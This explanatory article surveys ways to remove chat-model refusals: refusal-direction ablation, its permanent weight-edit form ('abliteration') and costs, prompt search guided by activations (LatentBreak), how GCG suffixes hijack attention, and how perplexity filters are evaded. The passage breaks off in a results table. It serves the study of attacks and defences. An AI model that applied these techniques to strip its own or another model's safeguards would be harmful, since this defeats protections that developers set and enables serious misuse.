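# Removing refusals by activation steering, compared with attacks that only read activations

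## Refusals, activations and levels of access

A chat model is a large language model (a program that continues text) trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Its developers also train it to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Two of the known ways around these refusals use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces a reply. In activation steering, an attacker changes those numbers while the model runs so that it doesn't refuse. In latent-guided prompt search, the attacker only reads them, and uses the readings to look for a wording of the request that the unchanged model will answer. The two methods assume attackers with different levels of access to the model, and much of the argument about how important each method is depends on that difference.

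### How a chat model comes to refuse

The first stage of training, pre-training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of internet text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual later stages in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on a small set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

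Models learn to refuse in these later stages of training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the process as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. The paper studies a side effect called overrefusal, in which the model also refuses harmless queries. Safety training does not necessarily erase what a model learned in pre-training, and NIST lists attacks that aim to restore harmful capabilities.

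Current models do not all refuse in the same way. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This made the models too sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave a detailed answer to a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reinforcement learning reward to h × s, where h scores an answer's helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a cautious, high-level answer can get a substantial one.

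In a model trained like that, refusal is one of three kinds of reply, alongside the direct answer and the restricted one, so it is less clear what a "refusal signal" inside the model would indicate. The best-known experiments concern the older behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models (models whose weights anyone can download and run), which refused nearly all harmful requests without intervention.

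### Activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are different for every prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then does two things to that vector x. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the MLP, works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to what was there before:

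x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, and that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. Here, an activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 20-token prompt yields about 2.6 million numbers.

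The individual numbers in these activations have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which survive such a rotation. The standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives a result close to "king" minus "queen", and this difference points along something like gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If an activation has a large projection onto the furriness direction, meaning that it extends far in that direction, the model is representing its input as strongly involving fur.

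The architecture partly explains why a model would represent a concept as a direction. Each layer adds vectors to a shared sum, and later layers extract information from that sum by linear projection. If a layer adds roughly the same vector whenever a concept is present, every later layer can easily detect the concept. This makes directions a natural format, but it doesn't prove that every concept uses one, and the MLP steps are not linear. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

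To find a direction for refusal, researchers usually take a difference in means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a refusal direction r, along which the model's activations on requests it refuses differ from those on requests it answers. Because the refused requests are also dangerous and the answered ones are not, r may reflect the model's recognition of harm as well as its tendency to refuse.

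Someone who has a direction can use it in two ways. The first is to compute the projection of an activation x onto it, r̂ · x, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. That gives a single number and leaves x as it was. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations to detect something such as a harmful request, often does little more than compare such a number with a threshold. The second is to change x. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the basic formula for steering:

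h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α its strength. If α is too small, steering has little effect, and if it is too large, the text can become incoherent. Steering can add refusals as well as remove them. The system built by Lee and colleagues reads the prompt's activations and adds a refusal vector only when they indicate, say, hate speech, because a model that always receives the vector also refuses harmless prompts.

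Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, call the two uses measurement and intervention and test them separately. They test measurement by how often a probe classifies prompts correctly, and intervention by whether changing the activations makes the opening of a compliant answer more likely than the opening of a refusal. They also warn that a direction learned in one context often fails in another, for example when the requests move from plain wording to role-play. The direction may reflect a feature that merely accompanied harm in the first set of prompts, or the model may encode harm differently in the two styles. Fitting one direction to more varied prompts helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

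### Threat models and the ladder of access

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what limits them. Saying that an attack works means little without one. NIST treats goals, capabilities and knowledge as separate headings. The goal here is what NIST calls misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. *Activation Surgery* (2026), which describes an attack on internal states, limits the attacker by assuming they lack the data or computing power to fine-tune a model.

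Access comes in degrees, and it helps to set them out as a ladder.

| Access | What it allows | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Sending prompts and reading replies | Reword a request by trial and error, by hand or with a second model |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how likely each next token was | Search for prompts that make an agreeing reply more likely |
| Read-only activations | Seeing the internal vectors without changing them | Train probes, or run a latent-guided prompt search |
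| Gradients | Computing how a change of input would change an activation or output | Aim the search at the changes that promise most |
| Changes to activations | Overwriting the vectors while the model runs | Steer, for instance by directional ablation, which removes everything along one direction |
| Changes to weights | Editing or retraining the model for good | Fine-tune refusals away, or build the effect of directional ablation into the weights |

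The last two levels give write access. Gradient access, in the middle, is harder to classify. It changes nothing in the model, but computing a gradient means working backwards through every layer, which normally requires the weights. The best-known attack of this type, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes an agreeing reply more likely when added after the request.

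Most careful work on these levels comes from people who want outside auditors to have more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs only), grey-box access (some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities) and white-box access (everything, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction, which is almost exactly the one in dispute here. It classes observing activations as grey-box and the ability to "view and change" internal states as white-box.

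The levels of access are not in strict order, though. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, since a company can sell it as a service. The customer supplies examples and the company retrains the model, so the customer can change the weights without seeing anything inside the model. Casper and colleagues instead reserve fine-tuning for higher levels of access. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any process on a model through an interface, including computing gradients and steering, but cannot copy its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all these levels of access at once.

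### One label for reading and writing

The distinction between modifying activations and only reading them comes from *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025), a prompt-search attack that replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms, guided by the model's activations. They write that earlier jailbreaks using a model's internal space, including the method by Arditi and colleagues, require modifying activations during inference (while the model is running), whereas their own "only requires access to them, without altering the model itself."

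Yet both papers call their attack "white-box", and both are right by the usual definition, because the term describes what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and treats the power to modify a model's parameters as a separate capability, "model control". *Activation Surgery* also uses the term for an attacker who overwrites internal states but leaves the weights unchanged. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether an attack needs to read activations, replace them, or edit the model permanently.

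People use the word "jailbreak" both for attacks made through prompts and for changes to the model itself. NIST uses it for prompt attacks and calls removing refusals by modifying the model "fine-tuning circumvention", but Arditi and colleagues call their edit of the weights a jailbreak.

Read-only attacks are not necessarily available to many more people than steering is. Mura and colleagues say that their method suits only settings where attackers can access "parameters and activations", and an attacker with the parameters on their own machine can usually steer as well. The distinction matters in practice in two cases: when someone can see activations but not change them, or when a prompt found on one model also works on another.

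### Scoring an attack

Studies of both methods report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. A person or a program has to decide whether each response counts as a success. Keyword scoring looks for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and counts any answer without one as a success. It takes little compute and catches rote refusals, but it counts nonsense as a success and misses harmful answers that open with an apology. It also works poorly for models with the newer style of safety training, because a safe, general answer without an apology would count as a successful attack.

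A harm classifier is a model that assesses whether an answer is harmful. Arditi and colleagues used both kinds of score on the same answers, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, because an answer without an apology may still be incoherent or harmless. Classifiers also make mistakes. Mura and colleagues, who relied on one, doubt whether automatic judgements reliably reflect real-world harm and note that the classifier may also be manipulated.

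The main test sets are HarmBench, from which both papers took 159 "standard" harmful requests, and JailbreakBench, which has 100.

### Where the two views part

Steering is simpler because one direction, or one edit of the weights, works for every request. Prompt search has to start again for each request, but it produces ordinary text that anyone can send to an unmodified copy of the model.

How well this simple method works depends on how the model represents refusal. If a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction removes refusal. However, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites later work that suggests a more complicated structure. In one paper, models encode harm and refusal separately, and another divides refusal into recognising a harmful request and acting on that recognition. In that case, an attack might suppress refusal while the model still recognises the harm,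 or prevent the model from recognising the harm so that it never starts to refuse.

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a poor answer, and a reworded request may get a fluent answer to a milder question than the original. People running open-weight models routinely have write access, but customers of closed models rarely do, and it is unclear who would have only read access. Prompt search could still work against closed models if prompts found on one model succeed against another, but Mura and colleagues did not test this.

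The defences that work depend on the attacker's access. A company can screen prompts on its own servers, but somebody running an edited copy of the model at home will leave the filter out. Keeping the weights secret stops that person, but does not by itself block a prompt that someone else found using a different model.

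## Subtracting the refusal direction

The argument that write access is enough to remove a model's refusals rests mainly on experiments that Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024. In each of 13 chat models, they found a single vector that controlled whether the model refused. Other researchers had already developed most of the parts of their method, largely for other purposes.

### Steering before June 2024

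Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that two short prompts are enough to make a usable steering vector. They ran a model on a pair such as "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model processed an unrelated prompt. A vector for weddings raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The researchers steered topic, sentiment and toxicity, but not refusal.

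*Representation Engineering* (2023), which followed two months later, lists three ways to change an activation: add or subtract a vector, add it with a sign that depends on the activation, or remove the activation's whole component along it. The third is the same as directional ablation. The paper's work on harmful requests was mostly protective. In Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chat model, amplifying a direction for harmfulness raised refusals from 16% to 83% on harmful prompts with a GCG suffix attached. But in one experiment, adding a vector for happiness made Llama 2 13B comply with all 500 harmful instructions in a test set, none of which it had complied with before.

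Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, tried to remove refusals directly. They wrote 90 pairs of questions with matching grammar, one malicious and one benign, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the first and answered the second. For each pair they took the difference between the activations at the last token. They averaged these differences, set all but the coordinates that varied least from pair to pair to zero, and subtracted the result, which they call a "safety pattern", at every layer. A later revision of the paper reports that this raised the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests from 0.4% to 97% for Llama 2 7B. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 47.0% to 46.9%.

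This attack already worked, but it relied on selecting individual coordinates, which have no special status in the residual stream, and it used a different pattern at each layer. Arditi and colleagues needed only one whole vector per model.

### Choosing one vector

They started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat format inserts after the user's request. At these tokens, the model has read the whole request but has not started its reply. For every layer and template token, they computed the difference between the mean activations for the harmful and harmless instructions. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would therefore have 160 candidate directions.

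To choose among them, they tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Generating full answers for every candidate would have taken a lot of computation, so they looked only at the first token of the reply. Most models open their refusals in one or two stock ways, for example with the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of these opening tokens, the score is the log-odds of refusal:

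refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

A score of zero means even odds of refusal. The researchers chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest score on harmful instructions, among those that passed some further checks. Adding the vector had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. The researchers also excluded vectors from the last layers, because removing one of those might only stop the model from producing particular words. Selection took about an hour for the largest models.

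The requirement that adding the vector causes refusals helps rule out vectors whose removal stops refusals only by damaging something that refusing depends on. Adding such a vector would be unlikely to produce fluent refusals. In a separate test on 100 harmless requests, adding the vector did produce fluent refusals. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

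### Subtraction and ablation compared

There are two obvious ways to use the vector r against refusals. An attacker can subtract it, at the layer it came from:

x′ = x − r

Or they can ablate it, using the unit vector r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's own component along r̂, whatever its size. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and every token because a later layer could otherwise write the component back.

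Suppose that each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and that the mean activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a harmful request with the activation (5, 5). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation removes this component, giving (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting r instead gives (2, 1), which still has a component of 2 along r̂.

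| | Before | After subtracting r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (5, 5), component 7 | (2, 1), component 2 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 |
| Average harmless request | (1, 1), component 1.4 | (−2, −3), component −3.6 | (0.16, −0.12), component 0 |

The leftover component of 2 matters little to the attacker because it is close to the harmless average of 1.4. Subtraction causes a bigger problem for ordinary harmless requests (second row). It pushes their component from 1.4 to −3.6, far outside the range that the model normally produces, while ablation moves it only to 0.

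Arditi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Subtraction and ablation removed refusals about equally well, but subtraction did more damage elsewhere. They measured the damage with cross-entropy loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. On Gemma 7B's own answers to harmless requests, the loss was 0.20 with no intervention, 0.23 with ablation and 0.66 with subtraction.

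### From steering to an edited model

Ablation in this form needs software that intervenes at every step of the computation. Arditi and colleagues proved that an attacker can get the same result by editing the weights once and then running the model normally.

Each component of a layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix. Call the matrix W, its input t, and the activation before the write x. After the write, the activation is x + Wt. Ablating it gives

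x + Wt − r̂(r̂ · (x + Wt)) = [x − r̂(r̂ · x)] + [W − r̂r̂ᵀW]t

The first bracket is x after ablation. If x has no component along r̂ to begin with, this is just x. The second bracket is a new matrix,

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

which writes everything that W wrote except the part along r̂. Suppose the attacker replaces every writing matrix in this way, including the embedding matrix that turns tokens into the first vectors, and treats any constant terms likewise. The residual stream then starts with no component along r̂, and no later step adds one. Ablation would have nothing to remove, so the edited model and the steered model compute the same thing. This edit is weight orthogonalization.

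The example above can serve as a check. Suppose the stream is at (0.8, −0.6) and the next component writes (0, 5). The sum is (0.8, 4.4), which has a component of 4 along r̂. Ablating that component gives (−1.6, 1.2). The edited matrix instead writes (0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8). Adding that to (0.8, −0.6) also gives (−1.6, 1.2).

Directional ablation can be built into a model's weights as a permanent change, like fine-tuning, instead of being applied during each run. Subtracting a fixed vector can also be made permanent by changing a constant term in the previous layer. The attacker therefore needs write access only once. After that, anyone who gets a copy of the edited weights can use it like any other model, without special software or knowledge of activations. The edited weights W′ can't reproduce steering that depends on the prompt, as in the system that Lee and colleagues built,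 because they remove the same direction whatever the prompt.

The proof assumes that the output of W goes straight into the residual stream, which isn't true of every model. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ("abliteration" is a common nickname for these edits), notes that Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, among others, first multiply each coordinate of the output by its own factor. This can restore part of what the edit removed. For example, the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r̂, but doubling its second coordinate gives (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48. In such models, the simple weight edit is weaker than ablating the activations.

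### How many refusals it removes

The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (individual weights) and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For Llama 3 8B, ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. The share of answers that the harm classifier rated safe fell less, from 97% to 15%, so around one answer in seven was neither a stock refusal nor harmful. Some of these answers were correct. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B offered to help and then wrote that no such evidence exists.

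Arditi and colleagues also ran the edited Llama 2 and Qwen models on HarmBench to compare the results with those of published attacks. Under HarmBench's rules, each model keeps its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. An attacker with the weights can leave this prompt out, so the researchers tested the edited models with and without it.

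| Model | Unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt affects Llama 2 much more than Qwen. The content of the two models' prompts does not seem to fully explain this. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, but giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered success only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model. Across 12 different system prompts, success averaged 30.0% on edited Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on edited Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

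Written instructions can apparently still make an edited Llama 2 refuse, through some mechanism that doesn't depend on the ablated direction. This hardly matters to an attacker who controls the model, since they can delete the instructions. But it is evidence against the idea that a single direction carries all refusal in every model. With the system prompt in place, the edit also did worse on Llama 2 7B than GCG, which reached 34.5%, although GCG needs a separate search for each request.

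Arditi and colleagues estimate that the edit costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Attackers could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for comparison. Fine-tuning worked slightly better than ablation, leaving 8% of answers safe instead of 15%. However, it required 243 harmful requests with harmful answers, which someone had to generate and filter. Ablation requires harmful requests but no answers or gradient training.

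### What else changes in the model

Arditi and colleagues compared each edited model with the original on standard tests to see whether removing refusals had damaged its other abilities. MMLU scores hardly changed. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 51.8%. Scores on science questions and school mathematics also changed little for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on the mathematics test.

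Results for newer models are similar. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes MMLU results for six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a sample of 1,000 questions. Ablating the refusal direction changed accuracy by 2.1 points in Qwen3 32B and by less than one point in the other five. These are short multiple-choice questions, though, so the results are weak evidence about the quality of a long answer to a harmful request.

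TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was the exception. Scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited. The test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse. When asked, for example, why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, but the edited one gave reasons why governments might hide the truth. The direction therefore seems to affect how a model handles dubious premises as well as whether it refuses.

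The edit doesn't work by banning certain phrases, since an edited Llama 3 8B repeated one of its usual refusal sentences when the researchers asked it to. They also gave it five requests and asked which ones it should reject. It picked the same three as the original model, though its reasons made little sense. An edited model can apparently still sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable when asked, even though it no longer acts on the difference.

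Arditi and colleagues also examined four pairs of base and chat models. Base models, which have gone through pre-training only, don't refuse harmful requests. Yet the direction found in each chat model separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in the corresponding base model. Safety training seems to have linked refusal to a distinction that the base models already represented.

### Limits of the 2024 evidence

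Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one. They acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. They consider all their measures of coherence flawed. They warn that the results may not hold for models they didn't test, particularly larger ones and the leading companies' proprietary models.

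Young tested whether newer open-weight models are harder to edit. He compared five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, released 9 to 23 months apart. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model usually refused more of the 972 harmful prompts than the older one, but the difference ranged from 1 percentage point fewer refusals to 37 points more. Only the increase in the OLMo pair was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. A version of Gemma 4 refused more after the edit than before.

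These figures measure the refusals that remained after a fixed amount of searching for a good edit, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more. Still, they show that success rates from 2024 don't automatically apply to 2026 models, but they don't support the claim that each generation resists better than the last.

### Finding the direction without refusal phrases

The refusal score is the most fragile of the heuristics because it assumes that the attacker knows how a model begins its refusals. A response that starts with "I" might continue as "I cannot" or "I can do that". A model might also refuse in unusual words, or refuse everything, in which case the attacker can't tell from its wording which requests it represents as harmful.

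Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, replaced this score with one that ignores the model's output. Their candidates are still differences in means, so they still need one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The change is in how they choose between the candidates. Ablating a good refusal direction should make activations on harmful prompts look like those on harmless ones, and adding it should do the reverse. They measure both with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

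score = cos(harmless with r added, harmful) + cos(harmful with r ablated, harmless)

Each term compares average activations from the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. The method picks the candidate with the highest total. On ordinary models it performed about as well as the older selection method, though sometimes worse.

Siu and colleagues tested this method with a system prompt that made models refuse every request. When the prompt was present only while they chose between the candidate directions, the result hardly changed, and ablation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5 72B once they removed the prompt. When the prompt was also present while they computed the differences in means, success on the same model dropped to 17%. Success on Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 83% to 78%, and on Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 63% to 84%. So an attacker can do without refusal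 phrases, but in some models they still need a contrast between requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers.

Siu and colleagues also tested a gentler kind of ablation, which others had proposed earlier. Ordinary ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, although harmless requests don't normally have a component of exactly zero. The alternative sets it to the harmless average. If m is the mean harmless activation,

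x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x) + r̂(r̂ · m)

In the two-dimensional example, (5, 5) becomes (1.64, 0.52), whose component along the refusal direction is 1.4, the same as the harmless mean. Which version works better depends on the model. In the test where the system prompt affected only the choice of direction, ordinary ablation succeeded on none of the harmful requests to Gemma 2 27B, while the alternative succeeded on 53%. On Qwen2.5 72B, ordinary ablation succeeded on 89% and the alternative on 57%.

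They also took models that had lost most of their refusals and added a refusal direction to bring the refusals back. At the lowest strength, this reduced compliance with harmful requests by 10 to 20%. At higher strengths, the effect sometimes shrank or reversed, although we would expect it to grow if refusal simply increased along a line.

### Where the prompts come from

A difference in means also depends on which prompts go into it. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) suggests using the examples on which the model learned to refuse. Safety training data often contain both harmful requests with refusals and benign requests with helpful answers, which is the contrast the method needs. The paper proves that a difference in means from the training data points along the shortest route from refusal to compliance under strict conditions: the activations must have an elliptical distribution,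 and a flat boundary perpendicular to one of its axes must separate the two groups.

They tested the idea on Tülu 3 8B, an open-weight model with public training data. They built one vector from each of seven safety datasets, three of which had been used to train Tülu. They scored each vector's steerability from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of refused harmful requests it can turn into compliance and the share of answered harmless requests it can turn into refusal. This measure is generous because a request counts if any tested strength works. Vectors from the three training datasets scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and those from the other four scored between 0.73 and 0.98.

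The simplest explanation for this advantage is that Tülu's training datasets contain clear, well-matched examples, and that it matters little whether the model has seen them before. Bodin and colleagues rebuilt the same seven vectors from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which as far as anyone knows did not train on any of these datasets, and tested them on that model. The vectors from Tülu's training data did better there too, with an average advantage of 0.09, compared with about 0.07 on Tülu. Examples from one dataset that Tülu's developers had left out of training also worked as well on Tülu as the examples they had included (0.93 and 0.92).

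Both models have 8 billion parameters and share the same base model, so the result may not extend to other models. If it does, keeping safety training data secret gives a developer little protection against steering, because an attacker who can change the activations can compute a good refusal direction from somebody else's public data.

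## Searching for prompts by reading activations

Subtraction and ablation change a model's activations directly. An attacker who sends only text can also change them, because activations depend on the prompt. If some wording lowers an activation's component along the refusal direction, it has part of the effect of subtraction without modifying the model.

### How a prompt can weaken the refusal signal

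Arditi and colleagues found a case of this in Qwen 1.8B, using one adversarial suffix that worked, a nonsense string of the kind that GCG finds. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused, each by itself, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. It was high for the bare instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Since random suffixes didn't have this effect, the drop can't be explained by extra text at the end of the prompt diluting the signal.

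They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each attention step consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that added most to it. These heads normally attend to the request, including its harmful words. With the adversarial suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. The suffix therefore reduces how much of the signal the heads write, while ablation removes the signal after they have written it.

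That evidence came from one suffix and one small model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale, using GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combining them with 741 harmful instructions. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply, successful attacks consistently failed. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed. Suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to dominate these tokens more, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Damping the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens cut GCG's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, and from 60% to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B.

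This seems to conflict with an earlier finding in *Representation Engineering* that adversarial suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely intact. Both findings can be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, so that a suffix suppresses the representation of refusal without much effect on that of harmfulness.

Attackers can also reach such states without seeing them. *LASH* (2026) describes an attack that uses only text access to compose new prompts from existing jailbreaks. These prompts brought the model's internal states closer to those of successful attacks before the model began its reply. So reading activations isn't necessary for finding a prompt that works, though it might make the search more efficient.

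### The case for leaving the model alone

A model that refuses usually replies with some version of "I can't help with that", whether or not the attacker's wording came close to working. Someone who sees only replies therefore learns little from a failed attempt. Reading an activation gives the attacker a graded score, which makes it possible to keep a small improvement and build on it.

The search produces ordinary text for an unmodified model, so a prompt that works reveals a weakness in the model as people use it. A successful steering attack reveals less about such weaknesses. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025), which describes an attack that replaces internal states during a run, acknowledges that its experiments measure vulnerability to someone with internal access and do not estimate how feasible the attack would be through weaker interfaces.

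This is a strong argument for taking prompt search seriously, but it depends on experiments showing that the prompts work on models that refuse well and that reading activations contributes something that rewording alone would not.

### Rewording towards the harmless average

LatentBreak, the attack by Mura and colleagues, is the clearest example of a search guided by readings. It begins with the average activation μ over a set of harmless requests. For a candidate rewording p′ with activation z(p′), the score is the ordinary distance to that average:

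d(p′) = ‖z(p′) − μ‖

A language model proposes near-synonyms for words in the harmful request. The search keeps a replacement only if it lowers d and a language model check finds that the request still has the same intent. A harm classifier then decides whether the victim model's reply counts as a success.

In the two-dimensional example, the harmful request has the activation (5, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The distance between them is √(4² + 4²) = 5.66. Suppose that two rewordings both preserve the intent:

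| | Activation | Distance from (1, 1) | Component along r̂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | (5, 5) | 5.66 | 7 | |
| First rewording | (4, 3) | 3.61 | 4.8 | Kept |
| Second rewording | (6, 4) | 5.83 | 6.8 | Dropped |

The search drops the second rewording, even though it slightly lowers the component along the refusal direction, because distance from the average harmless request also includes differences of topic or style that have nothing to do with refusal. The first rewording is a clear improvement, but its component of 4.8 is still far above the harmless average of 1.4. Ablation would have set the component to 0 in one step, while a prompt search can only choose among the activations that real wordings produce.

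In real models, the movement may be even smaller. Mura and colleagues plotted activations from Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B in two dimensions. Successful prompts from GCG and other attacks formed compact clusters near the harmless requests, while LatentBreak's successful prompts had moved only slightly from where they started. Mura and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. If it holds, a request's activations don't have to resemble those of harmless requests for the model to answer it, and some refusals may depend on small differences in wording.

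### The perplexity filter

LatentBreak's main advantage is supposed to be that its prompts look normal. One way to check this automatically is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave token i the probability pᵢ, the perplexity of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × (log p₁ + … + log p_T) )

If a language model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. Ordinary sentences score low and random strings score very high, so a company can block prompts that score above some threshold before they reach its model.

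An attacker can easily fool a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt by putting fluent text before a nonsense suffix. If a 500-token passage with a perplexity of 20 precedes a 25-token suffix with a perplexity of 20,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 28. Mura and colleagues therefore measured perplexity in a ten-token window that moved along the prompt, and used the highest value. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts.

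For one request in the LatentBreak paper, the highest perplexity in any window was 85 in the original wording, 127 after LatentBreak's changes and more than 320,000 with a GCG suffix. LatentBreak's low perplexity is a side effect of replacing words with plausible alternatives.

### Results on 13 models

The test used 13 open-weight models and the 159 standard HarmBench requests. For comparison, the table includes the Simple Adaptive Attack (SAA), which combines a long fixed template with a suffix that the attacker chooses using output probabilities. R2D2 is a model trained to resist adversarial suffixes. The last two models have circuit breakers, a form of training that makes harmful internal states interrupt the reply.

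| Model | No attack | LatentBreak | LatentBreak, filtered | SAA | SAA, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 3.1% |
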